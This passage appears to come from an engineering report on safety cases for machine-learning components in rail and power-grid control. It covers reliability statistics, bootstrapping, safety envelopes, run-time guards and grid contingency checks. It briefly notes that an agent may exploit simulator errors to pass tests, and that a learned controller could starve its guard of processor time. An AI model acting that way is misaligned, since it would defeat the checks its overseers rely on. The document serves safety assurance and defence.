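The calculation also assumes that the recommendations are independent, but they are not. The grid is in almost the same state five minutes after a decision, so an adviser that was right the first time will probably be right again. If all 288 recommendations in a day were either right or wrong together, the year would contain only 365 independent trials, and the bound would be 0.82 per cent of days. The bound per recommendation would also be 0.82 per cent, 288 times as high as before, because every recommendation on a bad day would be wrong. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to tests that may depend on one another, but no statistical method can make up for having data from only one winter.

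Faster testing looks more promising. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, and an adviser handles twelve an hour, so it has far fewer chances to fail. Butler and Finelli give a formula for the expected time until a test finds the first failure. If a computer can simulate and judge one recommendation in a tenth of a second, and the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the result is:

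0.1 seconds × 12 per hour ÷ 10⁻⁹ per hour = 1.2 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 38 years

A hundred computers could do this in less than five months, and could support the target with 95 per cent confidence in about three times as long. Butler and Finelli accept that the arithmetic therefore does not rule out such a test for a slow system. But they warn that a slow system usually takes longer to run on each input, and that checking an answer may take longer than producing it.

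Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests possible, but that the result then depends on the test harness (the software that imitates the environment) and the test oracle (whatever decides if an output was right). An agent that has learned to exploit an error in its simulator will pass a billion tests in that simulator. The tests must also present situations as often as they occur in reality, and nobody knows those frequencies exactly for a network with changing traffic or generation.

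Companies could instead repair the component after every failure and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program, whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Even the trend is doubtful for learned components, because retraining can change the response to any input, while a programmer can correct one line of code without changing the others. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that repeated repairs might make the failure rate rise and fall with no clear direction.

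### Adding what is known beforehand

The 50–50 rule applies when nobody knows anything about the system except its test record. Engineers know more than that about an interlocking, because they have read the design and proved parts of it. An assessor can use Bayesian inference to combine this knowledge with the test results. The assessor expresses the knowledge as a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and then updates it with the results.

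Few assessors can justify a complete prior. They may have reason to be 90 per cent confident that a system meets its goal but no idea how to distribute the remaining 10 per cent of probability. If they choose a distribution for convenience, its shape may determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only the part of the prior they can defend and calculates with the least favourable prior that fits it. The result may be too pessimistic, but it can't be too optimistic unless the assessors' own input was.

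Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars. They calculated how many miles the cars must drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the cars are as safe as human drivers in the United States. Classical statistics gives 275 million miles. An assessor who was 90 per cent confident before the test that the cars were a hundred times safer than people needs 69 million. If the assessor's prior confidence was 10 per cent, the figure rises to 476 million.

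For a test without failures, the least favourable prior has a simple form. Either the system meets a very strict goal, or its failure rate is just above the bound that the assessor wants to claim, where it breaks the claim but is hardest to detect. If *θ* is the prior confidence in the goal, *p* the bound and *n* the number of decisions without a failure, the confidence afterwards is approximately:

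θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For the adviser's perfect year and the bound of 2.85 × 10⁻⁵, this gives a confidence of 99.4 per cent if the prior confidence was 90 per cent, and 69 per cent if it was 10 per cent. For a stricter bound of one failure in a million recommendations, the same year raises confidence only from 90 per cent to 91, or from 10 per cent to 11. A stricter claim therefore depends more on what the assessor knew before the adviser made its first recommendation.

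Engineers lack that knowledge about a learned component. Zhao and colleagues note that engineers can prove the design of much conventional software correct, but not the design of a machine-learning system. They suggest taking the prior confidence from simpler safety subsystems that do not use machine learning. Bishop and colleagues likewise consider it plausible that a simple, well-verified monitor in a protected environment has no dangerous faults, but implausible that a complex control function built on machine learning has none.

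The prior for conventional software rests on weaker evidence than this contrast implies. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how much the recommended development practices improve the chances of success, and complained that users of IEC 61508 could not agree on what following those practices proves. Expensive, carefully checked systems have failed badly. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of not starting properly. But conventional software does have a long record, including no modern aircraft accidents caused by failures of verification, and learned control-room tools have no comparable record yet.

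### Building confidence from operation

Bootstrapping lets a company put a system into service after less testing. The company runs the system on a small scale for a short time, uses the failure-free record to justify longer or larger operation, and then repeats the process. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that must survive 10⁹ hours over its whole life. Only a few copies are in service in the first year, so confidence for about 10⁵ hours is enough. If the assessor is already 95 per cent confident that the system has no faults, *n* hours without failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours, so 10⁴ hours of testing suffice.

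Bishop and colleagues calculated how much this multiplier depends on the prior. The table below gives their results for a 95 per cent chance of no further mishap. The last column applies them to an adviser that has just completed a year without a mishap.

| Prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault | Future operation covered, relative to past operation | After one perfect year |
|---|---|---|
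| 92% | 5 times | 5 years |
| 82% | 1 time | 1 year |
| 50% | 0.2 times | about 10 weeks |
| 7% | 0.04 times | about 2 weeks |

An assessor who can justify only 7 per cent would have to stop and reassess after two weeks, despite the perfect year. Introducing the adviser in more control rooms uses up the period faster, because ten copies accumulate ten weeks of operation in one week. Bishop and colleagues find the method best suited to small fleets that do well-understood work in protected surroundings, such as driverless metro trains. Many control-room tools are also used in small numbers, but a national grid in a storm is not a protected environment.

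The method works only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes, and if past operation is representative of future operation. A summer of operation therefore does not justify a prediction for winter. In this version of the calculation, a single mishap eliminates the confidence. Researchers have developed extensions for systems that change, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that several of them carry over the old record by assuming that the change was an improvement. For a retrained network, that assumption would also have to be proved.

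When a system moves to a new setting, evidence from the old one can raise confidence only up to a limit. In a numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80 per cent confidence, which rises to 84.4 per cent after 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to about 89.9 per cent, and further ones add almost nothing. A company that buys an adviser with a perfect record on another country's grid should expect a similar limit.

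Philip Koopman, an American specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argues in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022) that a record of mishap-free testing does not show that further testing is safe, and that bootstrapping exposes other road users to undue risk. An outline of the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), adds that testing without a driver in the car is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix this. Koopman would use the safety case rather than mileage to decide when to extend operation.

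Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman's criticism applies to bootstrapping from test results alone, and that he accepts the method when it starts from justified prior confidence. But in his own summary, Koopman also rejects arguments that a system is "probably perfect", which are close to what the method needs. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but they consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the first day and the company uses its experience to reduce the estimate further.

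Others consider bootstrapping unavoidable. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as proof that thorough assessments before operation can be badly wrong. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) summarises their conclusion that, since any such assessment may be mistaken, every new system goes through a period in which operation tests the claim, and the company can only choose how carefully to manage that period.

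The two sides disagree less than they seem to about learned components in control rooms. Both reject a safety case based only on a good record, and both want a reason for confidence before operation begins. Koopman's objection is strongest when the component acts alone, because the public then bears the risk of the experiment. The risk is lower if operators check each recommendation, but the record then reflects the combined performance of operator and component and provides little evidence about the component alone.

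The prior confidence could come from a guard, a conventional part that checks the learned component and intervenes. It can be simple enough to verify with the methods used on interlockings. Verifying a guard once does not justify reusing it everywhere, however. Bishop and colleagues caution that nobody can estimate how well a guard works without knowing the system it monitors, because that system determines which dangerous situations the guard has to catch.

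## Safety envelopes: a conventional guard around a learned controller

A safety envelope is the set of states from which a conventional controller can still keep the system safe. Engineers calculate this set, and a guard hands control to the conventional controller before the system leaves the envelope. If the calculation is right, it holds for any command the learned component gives, so an assessor can judge the guard largely without knowing which mistakes that component makes. Engineers call this run-time assurance because the guard runs its checks while the system operates.

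Some fighter aircraft already carry such a system, with a human in place of the AI. In May 2016 a student pilot fainted during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its collision avoidance system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce the method. The recovery did not depend on why the aircraft was diving, so it would have worked the same way if a neural network had commanded the dive.

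### The four parts

Suppose a learned controller sets the speed of a train. Many times a minute, the system goes through the same cycle:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes an acceleration or a brake setting.
2. The guard calculates whether the train could still stop in time if it followed the proposal for one more cycle.
3. The backup controller, which here only has to apply the brakes, keeps its own command ready.
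4. The switch passes on the learned controller's command if the check succeeds and the backup's command if it fails.

This arrangement is called the Simplex architecture. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues about the aviation standard of that name, traces the term to work by Seto and others in 1998 and cites Sha's 2001 summary of the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. Engineers first wanted Simplex so they could try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and update control software while it ran, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies it to deep learning. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777, where a complex controller does the optimised flying and a simpler one, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within that design's envelope.

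The backup does not have to do the learned controller's job, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to Simplex. An emergency brake, for example, cannot keep a train to its timetable, but it does so little that engineers can verify it.

Designers normally have to prove in advance that the backup controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof, so even the backup could be a neural network. In one of its case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding although the controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. The safety case then depends almost entirely on the checks. A network company that already has a simple, proven backup would gain little from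 this version.

### Which states the envelope contains

A rule such as "the train must not pass the end of its movement authority" divides all states into allowed and forbidden ones. The envelope contains only those allowed states from which the backup can keep the system in allowed states from then on. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall, so its state is allowed, but it is outside the envelope because nothing can now prevent the crash.

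The backup must keep the system safe indefinitely, so it needs to reach a state that it can safely maintain, such as a train standing still or an aeroplane flying in a circle. If it reaches that state within a known time and breaks no rule on the way, engineers only have to calculate its behaviour up to that point.

The shape of the envelope therefore depends on the backup and on physics, not on the learned controller. Stronger brakes enlarge the envelope, and a slow switch to the backup shrinks it.

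Engineers can calculate the whole envelope before the system goes into service, so the guard only has to compare the present state with it, which is quick. For complicated systems, this calculation may be intractable, or feasible only if it excludes many safe states. Alternatively, the guard can repeatedly simulate the backup from the present state and intervene when the simulation comes too close to breaking a rule. Hobbs and colleagues find that this method handles a changing environment better, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. The backup should therefore bring the system to rest quickly.

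### A train at 40 metres per second

Let the train travel at 40 m/s (144 km/h) towards the end of its movement authority. Two seconds pass between the moment when the guard ought to act and the moment when the brakes take hold. The brakes then slow the train by 0.7 m/s every second. It needs:

40 × 2 + 40² ÷ (2 × 0.7) ≈ 80 + 1,143 = 1,223 metres

The guard has to act while at least that much track remains. With 1,222 metres left, the train is still on track it is allowed to use, but it is outside the envelope.

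The table shows what happens if the reaction takes longer or the rails are wet. The braking rate of 0.5 m/s² for wet rails is an example, because the real value depends on the train and the line. The last column gives the speed at which the train would pass the end of its authority if the guard still acted at 1,223 metres.

| Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed | Speed at the end of authority if the guard acts at 1,223 m |
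|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.7 m/s² | 1,223 m | 0 km/h |
| 5 s | 0.7 m/s² | 1,343 m | 47 km/h |
| 2 s | 0.5 m/s² (wet) | 1,680 m | 77 km/h |
| 5 s | 0.5 m/s² (wet) | 1,800 m | 86 km/h |

Wet rails add 457 metres to the stopping distance, while three more seconds of reaction time add 120. Someone who reviews this safety case should therefore ask about the braking rate before the speed of the computer. In the third row, the train runs past the limit at 77 km/h even though the guard works as its designers specified.

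Even the first row is a little optimistic, because it assumes the train keeps a constant speed during the two seconds. The envelope has to work whatever the learned controller does, and the worst thing the controller can do in that time is accelerate. If it accelerated at 0.5 m/s², the train would be travelling at 41 m/s when the brakes took effect and would need 1,282 metres.

The two seconds also have to cover every delay: the interval between sensor readings, the calculation, the switch and the build-up of brake pressure. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), requires designers to account for the whole chain from sensor input to the end of the recovery. Automatic train protection already makes such calculations, so a learned speed controller already has a guard on lines equipped with it.

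### Control barrier functions

A guard that allows everything until the last moment and then applies full braking gives passengers a rough ride. A control barrier function limits the learned controller gradually instead. The condition, as Ames, Coogan and colleagues give it in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), is:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *x* is the state of the system, here the train's position and speed.
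- *u* is the command, here an acceleration, which is negative when the train brakes.
- *h*(*x*) measures how far inside the envelope the state lies. It is positive inside, zero at the edge and negative outside.
- *ḣ*(*x*, *u*) is the rate at which *h* changes if the system is in state *x* and receives command *u*.
- *α* is a function that engineers choose. It rises with *h* and is zero when *h* is zero.

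*h* is allowed to fall quickly deep inside the envelope, and more slowly as the system nears the edge. At the edge, *h* is not allowed to fall at all, so the system cannot cross it.

For the train, set the two-second delay aside and let *h* be the distance to the end of the authority minus the braking distance, *v*² ÷ (2 × 0.7), where *v* is the speed. Let *α*(*h*) be 0.1 × *h*, in metres per second. The condition then becomes:

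u ≤ 0.7 × (0.1 × h ÷ v − 1)

At 40 m/s and with 400 metres to spare, the right-hand side is zero, so the train may hold its speed but not accelerate. With 200 metres to spare it must brake at 0.35 m/s² or more, and with nothing to spare it must brake at the full 0.7 m/s². If the engineers raised *α* from 0.1 to 0.2, the train could hold its speed until it had only 200 metres to spare, but would then have to brake more sharply. A smaller *α* therefore gives a smoother ride but uses more track, while the edge stays in the same place.

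The guard selects the command closest to the learned controller's output among those that satisfy the condition, so a safe command passes through unchanged. Ames and colleagues also show how to construct *h* by simulating a backup manoeuvre from the present state and taking the smallest margin that occurs along the way.

They also prove that the condition steers a system back if noise or a model error has pushed it outside the envelope. The train as described could not benefit from this, because returning would take more braking than 0.7 m/s², which the calculation assumes is the most the train has. That is a good reason to calculate with weaker brakes than the train really has.

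*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 test of a guard based on this theory on a modified F-16. The guard blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, and the backup's share grows as the aircraft nears the edge of the safety envelope. The pilot tried to exceed limits on altitude, g-force and airspace. The guard completed all 14 test points, although the aircraft exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the guard's simplified model did not match the real actuators. Near the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed as control moved back and forth between the pilot and the backup.

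The flights are evidence that such a guard can hold a fast machine at its limits for a sustained period. Because a human gave the commands, they don't show how often a learned controller would trigger the guard. The overshoots confirm that the mathematical guarantee applies to the model, and to the aircraft only as far as the model matches it.

### With and without a separate safety function

Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, present two designs for adding AI to a control system that already works. Both keep the existing control logic as the backup, and a guard selects in each cycle whether the AI or the existing logic controls the process. The designs differ in their other protections.

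One design has a separate safety function, like the trip system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. If the AI behaves badly and the old logic does not take over in time, the safety function stops the process. The company loses production, but nobody is harmed. Winther and Fredriksen therefore regard the AI in this design as mainly a reliability problem, and the guard's task is to prevent needless shutdowns. The one addition they ask for in the safety case is evidence that neither the AI nor the guard can affect the safety function.

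As with the grid's relays, the AI could trigger the safety function more often than the old safety case allowed for. Winther and Fredriksen say the existing control system keeps the number of these demands acceptable, but they do not make the same claim about the new one. A company should add that claim to its safety case, because every safety function fails on some small share of the occasions when the process needs it.

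In the other design, the control logic itself keeps the system safe and nothing stands behind it. The guard and the old logic now carry the whole burden, and the company has to prove three claims:

- Timely detection: the guard notices that the system is outside its defined bounds and transfers control before the state becomes unsafe.
- A capable backup: the old control logic can avoid an unsafe state once it has control.
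- No interference: neither the AI nor the guard can make the old control logic fail.

Winther and Fredriksen prefer the design with a separate safety function but consider the other viable in many situations, depending on how fast the process can change. A train with more than a kilometre of track ahead gives the guard plenty of time, but a process that turns dangerous within milliseconds may be out of control before the switch operates.

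Neither design depends on knowing what happens inside the AI, so Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the AI may even keep learning in service. This answers part of the earlier objection that engineers have no fixed version to examine. Each change to the weights leaves the proof of the envelope valid but invalidates any measured figure, such as the number of interventions per month.

### The argument written as claims

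For a train without separate protection, the argument might run as follows in the form of goal structuring notation:

- Goal 1: The train passes the end of its movement authority no more often than the tolerable rate, whatever the learned controller commands.
- Context: Line L, speeds up to 40 m/s, braking of at least 0.7 m/s², and a reaction time of at most two seconds.
- Strategy: Argument over detection, recovery and independence.
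- Goal 2: The guard transfers control while the train still has at least its stopping distance ahead of it.
- Goal 3: From every state in which the guard can transfer control, the backup stops the train before the end of its authority.
- Goal 4: Neither the learned controller nor the guard can prevent the backup from braking.
- Solution for Goal 2: Proof of the guard's logic, measured delays, and limits on the error in position and speed.
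- Solution for Goal 3: Brake calculations, and brake tests on the most slippery rails that the context permits.
- Solution for Goal 4: Analysis of everything the parts share, such as power supply, processors and data links.

None of the goals concerns the learned controller's accuracy or training data, but the argument holds only while its context remains true. If there are wet leaves on the line, braking may fall below 0.7 m/s², leaving Goal 3 unsupported. The railway must either measure the condition of the rails and lower the speed accordingly, or base its calculations on the worst rail conditions all year.

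Goal 4 matters because a shared piece of software defeated the signallers' check on the Cambrian line. A learned controller could similarly defeat its guard by taking up so much time on a shared processor that the guard misses its deadline. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that the standard IEC 61508 requires engineers to look both for causes that would disable the two parts together and for failures that spread from one to the other. Once they have removed these, they can treat the learned controller as not safety-related. The guard, which engineers know how to build, then has to meet the safety integrity level that the controller would otherwise have needed.

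### What the aviation standard adds

ASTM wrote F3269 for uncrewed aircraft and notes that it may also suit crewed aircraft and aviation ground systems. It does not apply to trains or power grids, but companies in those industries could borrow several of its requirements.

A guard is useless if it calculates from a wrong position, so the standard puts an input manager in front of it to reject out-of-range values and compare measurements with one another. If a train appears to have moved five kilometres since the last reading, for instance, it has a faulty sensor.

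F3269 also distinguishes two easily confused limits. The predefined bounds are where the whole arrangement has failed, which for the train is the end of its authority. The trigger threshold is where the guard switches to the backup, which for the train is 1,223 metres plus a safety margin before the end of its authority. The backup operates between the two limits.

The standard then asks where the protection works at all. Its answer, called coverage, is the overlap of two sets:

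coverage = (states that some guard can judge) ∩ (states from which some backup can recover)

Suppose the guard works only where the train receives a reliable position, and engineers have proved the brakes only for gradients of up to 2 per cent. The coverage then excludes tunnels without a position signal and all steeper gradients, even those with perfect reception. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the revised standard, explain that the company must close such gaps with further guards and backups or forbid operation there. In a safety case, this means the operational design domain can be no larger than the coverage.

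### Minimising trust in the AI or earning it

Using a safety envelope involves a choice about where confidence in a safety case should come from. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two positions. In the dependability perspective, engineers minimise trust in the AI and surround it with simpler parts that they can verify. In the trustworthiness perspective, they try to earn trust in the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions.

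Bloomfield and Rushby lean towards dependability, because nobody understands a large network well enough for strong assurance. They also complain that work from the trustworthiness perspective often fails to assess realistically how much harm is possible and how much confidence that calls for. But they do not dismiss that perspective, because a guard may itself need machine learning, for example to recognise objects in a camera image, and then somebody has to examine the learned part. They therefore see a spectrum of safety cases, which rely to varying degrees on the quality of the AI.

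A company can find its place on that spectrum by looking at its guard. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if its guard uses no machine learning, either to observe the world or to act on it. Their example is an uncrewed aircraft that must stay within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system determines its position, and a conventional guidance system turns it back. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard depends on machine learning. For example, a self-driving car may use sound, human-written physics to check each planned move, but apply it to a neural network's picture of the road. If the network misses a pedestrian, the check can approve a move that kills her.

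The same braking formula can give a train an assured or an unassured guard, depending on its inputs. The guard is assured if the signalling system supplies the end of the train's movement authority and conventional sensors supply position and speed. If the train has to stop for a person whom a neural network must first recognise on camera, the guard is unassured, even if the formula is proved correct.

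Sometimes a company can change the operation so that it doesn't have to rely on an unassured guard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own isolated track, where it wouldn't need sophisticated perception. A fenced railway with no level crossings already comes close to this.

Unassured guards can still be useful as a middle layer. In nuclear power plants, a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range while it keeps running, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The strong safety claim depends only on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive. A learned guard could do the same for a railway by slowing the train early and gently, so that the crude, assured guard seldom has to act.

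### The price of a guard

A guard limits what the AI can achieve. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a guard that checks the AI's output will reject any output it cannot recognise as safe, even one smarter than a conventional algorithm's. Suppose a learned controller has worked out from experience that today's dry rails allow braking at 1.0 m/s². It could stop a train from 40 m/s within 880 metres, but the guard calculates with 0.7 m/s² and intervenes at 1,223 metres. The railway cannot use the 343 metres in between, however good the AI is.

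How much this matters depends on what the AI is meant to improve. An AI meant to fit more trains onto a crowded line needs the last few hundred metres, but one that saves energy by letting trains coast, or that chooses a better order at a junction, rarely does. Where the process is slow enough, Winther and Fredriksen recommend that the guard monitor the state of the system instead of the AI's output, so that it can intervene as late as possible. The company could also replace the guard's fixed braking rate with a measured one, but the safety case would then need evidence for the measurement.

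A guard can also intervene needlessly. If it checks a train once a second for 12 hours a day and raises a false alarm in one check per million, it will brake the train unnecessarily about 16 times a year. In a fleet of 100 trains, that is more than four times a day. False alarms had worse consequences in the original form of Simplex because, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) notes, the backup then kept control permanently. The version in that paper can return control to the neural network, but if it does so too readily, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers. ASTM calls this chattering and tells designers to prevent it, and to set an acceptable rate of false alarms in the specification.

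Before installing a guard, companies can measure how much it would reduce availability. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes experiments that ran the same simulated drives with and without a monitor, counting the dangerous situations it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) reduces such a comparison to three figures: the safety gained, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost. A supplier who quotes only the safety gained leaves out the availability the network company would lose. The first two figures don't measure this loss, since a guard that never let a train leave the station would do well on both.

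The hardest objection concerns the use of the old control logic as the backup. That logic may have run for 20 years without an accident, but it controlled the process throughout and rarely let it come near the edge of the envelope. As a backup, it takes over only at the edge, in whatever state the AI has left the process. Winther and Fredriksen accept that the company has to show that the old logic remains safe in this role. Its long record is weak evidence for that, much as a record from another country's grid would be. The proof and the tests have to start from the states at the edge, including combinations of speed, load and weather that would never have arisen under the old logic alone.

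The number of such takeovers counts as well. Suppose the learned controller brings a train to the edge 100 times a year, and the backup fails in one of every 10,000 takeovers:

100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour

This rate is more than 500 times the limit for train protection on the Cambrian lines. A better learned controller that reached the edge of the envelope once a year would reduce the rate a hundredfold, with the same guard and backup. The quality of the AI therefore still matters. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller, and ASTM advises designers not to use it to make up for a poor one. A company that relies on an envelope should state in its safety case how many takeovers a year it has assumed, and take the learned controller out of service if takeovers exceed that number.

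## What an envelope can check in each sector

A single train's braking curve is about the simplest envelope. A control room manages a whole network, and its learned component usually proposes a plan, such as a switching sequence or a new order of trains, instead of a brake setting. A guard can still check the plan before anyone carries it out. How much the check proves depends on what can go wrong in the sector, how quickly it happens, and what the guard can measure.

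### Power: the limits and the loss of any one element

A power line heats up as it carries more current. The metal expands, the line sags, and a relay eventually disconnects it. The thermal limit is the highest current that keeps the line within its temperature rating. Because heating takes time, a line can carry more than its permanent limit for some minutes.

Voltage limits set a permitted range at each substation. Voltage that is too high damages equipment, and voltage that is too low can keep falling until the grid can no longer meet demand. Stability limits are meant to keep generators across the whole grid turning in step. A fault or a very heavy power transfer can push some of them out of step, and their protection systems then disconnect them.

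The N-1 rule requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator, without breaking these limits. *N* stands for all the elements in service. Suppose a city draws 750 MW through three identical lines, each with a permanent limit of 400 MW:

750 ÷ 3 = 250 MW per line with all three in service

750 ÷ 2 = 375 MW per line after the loss of one

This grid meets the rule. A learned adviser might propose opening one of the three lines to relieve a transformer elsewhere. The other two would then carry 375 MW each, which is within the limit. But if one of them failed, the last line would carry all 750 MW, nearly twice its limit, and its relay would disconnect it, blacking out the city.

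### Simulating a switching plan in advance

Real lines are not identical, and current divides among all the available paths according to their electrical resistance and reactance. Nobody can work out the effect of a switching plan by hand, so the guard needs a simulation. It proceeds as follows:

1. A program called the state estimator combines measurements and breaker positions into one consistent picture of the grid.
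2. The simulator applies the first switching step to a copy of that picture and calculates the flows and voltages.
3. It removes each element from the copy in turn and repeats the calculation.
4. It does the same for every later step, because the grid passes through each intermediate state.
5. The guard rejects the plan if any result breaks a limit and no remedy would take effect in time.

North American control rooms already have most of this equipment. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists the state estimator among the critical systems, along with real-time contingency analysis, the tool that carries out step 3. Operators also verify their own plans by simulation, so the guard mostly makes an existing practice compulsory.

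The amount of calculation is manageable for one plan but grows quickly. For a grid with 1,000 elements and a plan with four steps:

4 × (1 + 1,000) = 4,004 calculations

At a hundredth of a second each, they take about 40 seconds on one processor. An adviser that compares 100 plans this way would need more than an hour. It can use a fast learned model to discard most plans, provided the one it recommends goes through the full check. An error in the learned model may then discard a good plan, but it cannot get a bad one past the full check. The guard should also repeat the check just before the switching, since the grid keeps changing while the operator reads the advice.

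Rejecting a switching plan does not make the grid safe, however, because an overloaded line stays overloaded. On a railway, a guard that overrules a learned speed controller can use the brakes to stop the train. A filter that only removes bad actions is therefore not a safety envelope for the grid. The company also needs a backup, such as a prepared change in the output of certain power stations, and the guard has to start it early enough.

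### The last time to decide

In the evening, the city's demand rises to 900 MW. If one of the three lines fails, the other two will carry 450 MW each. Suppose they can do so for 20 minutes, and the company accepts this because it can remove 100 MW from the lines in that time. A line fails at 17:00, so the deadline is 17:20. Subtracting each remedy's lead time from the deadline gives its last time to decide:

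| Remedy | Lead time | Last time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge a battery in the city | 1 minute | 17:19 |
| Switch part of the load to another supply route | 5 minutes | 17:15 |
| Raise the output of a power station in the city | 15 minutes | 17:05 |
| Start a cold gas turbine in the city | 40 minutes | 16:40 |

The operator would have had to order the turbine 20 minutes before the fault, so it can only serve as a preventive action, taken in case a line fails. The other three can also serve as remedial actions, taken after the failure. According to Mussi and colleagues, companies plan preventive actions when they can foresee the problem, when the lead time is critical or when the risk is high.

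The guard must act while there is still time to start the backup, whatever the learned adviser recommends. Suppose the adviser recommends switching because it is cheapest, but the power station is the only backup that the company has proved sufficient. The guard must act by 17:05 unless measurements already show that the switching has worked. If it waits until 17:15 to see whether the operator accepts the switching, it will be ten minutes too late to start the power station.

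Several other delays shorten this time. If the adviser calculates for three minutes and the operator needs two to read the result, the adviser must begin at 17:00, the moment of the fault. On a hot day the lines may reach their temperature limit four minutes sooner, so the adviser would have to begin at 16:56, before the fault. If the company insisted on waiting for advice, the power station could then no longer serve as a remedial action. A safety case that counts on a remedy should list each delay and state who or what measured it.

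### Learned grid agents behind a check

In Grid2Op, the AI4REALNET project's power grid simulator, an agent usually acts every five simulated minutes and can test an action on a forecast before taking it. The simulator disconnects lines that stay overloaded, and a run ends early if the grid collapses.

By September 2025, the project had built reinforcement-learning agents that divide the task among several levels or regions, and others that combine learning with decision trees. It had also built an agent that learned by imitation, using graded preferences among actions instead of a single right answer. CORDIS reports that this agent outperformed the project's deep reinforcement-learning baselines, but gives no figures. The test plan has 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios across the three sectors. Separate programs simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the testers measure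 how well an agent recovers.

Deliberate disturbances make for a harder test than ordinary days, but a safety case needs to know how much of a good result came from the agent and how much from the check. Suppose an agent with an N-1 check gets through 1,000 independent simulated weeks without a blackout. The rule for failure-free tests then gives, with 95 per cent confidence:

−ln(0.05) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.003 blackouts per week, or about one every 6.4 years

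This is a poor bound for a national grid, even if the simulator were perfect. If the check blocked 500 dangerous actions during the test, the good result depended on the check, and the company should base its claim on a proof that the check works. If the check never intervened, the test provides almost no evidence about the check. A supplier should therefore report how the agent performed alone, how it performed with the check, and how many actions the check blocked.

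Grid2Op, like a conventional N-1 check, normally calculates only the state in which the grid settles after each action. The agent has therefore trained without fast electrical events, and a guard that uses the same calculation will not catch the mistakes this causes.

### What a static check misses

A calculation of the settled state cannot show whether the grid reaches that state. When a power station fails, for example, the frequency begins to fall within a fraction of a second. The energy stored in the remaining spinning machines, which engineers call inertia, slows the fall. At the first moment the frequency changes at this rate:

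df/dt = −(f₀ × ΔP) ÷ (2 × E)

Here *f₀* is the normal frequency, *ΔP* the power lost and *E* the energy stored in the spinning machines. If a 50-hertz grid with 100,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1,000 megawatts, its frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. With half the stored energy, it falls by 0.5 hertz per second. If the frequency kept falling at this faster rate, it would take two seconds to reach 49 hertz, the level at which European grids begin to disconnect customers automatically.

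Suppose a learned optimiser replaces gas-fired generation with batteries at the same substations. The power flows do not change, so the thermal part of the N-1 check gives the same result, although the grid has lost much of its inertia. The batteries may react fast enough to make up for this, but the company has to show that separately.

Voltage can also become unstable before the grid settles. A dip slows electric motors, which then draw more current and pull the voltage down further. The settled-state calculation may therefore find an acceptable end point that the real grid never reaches.

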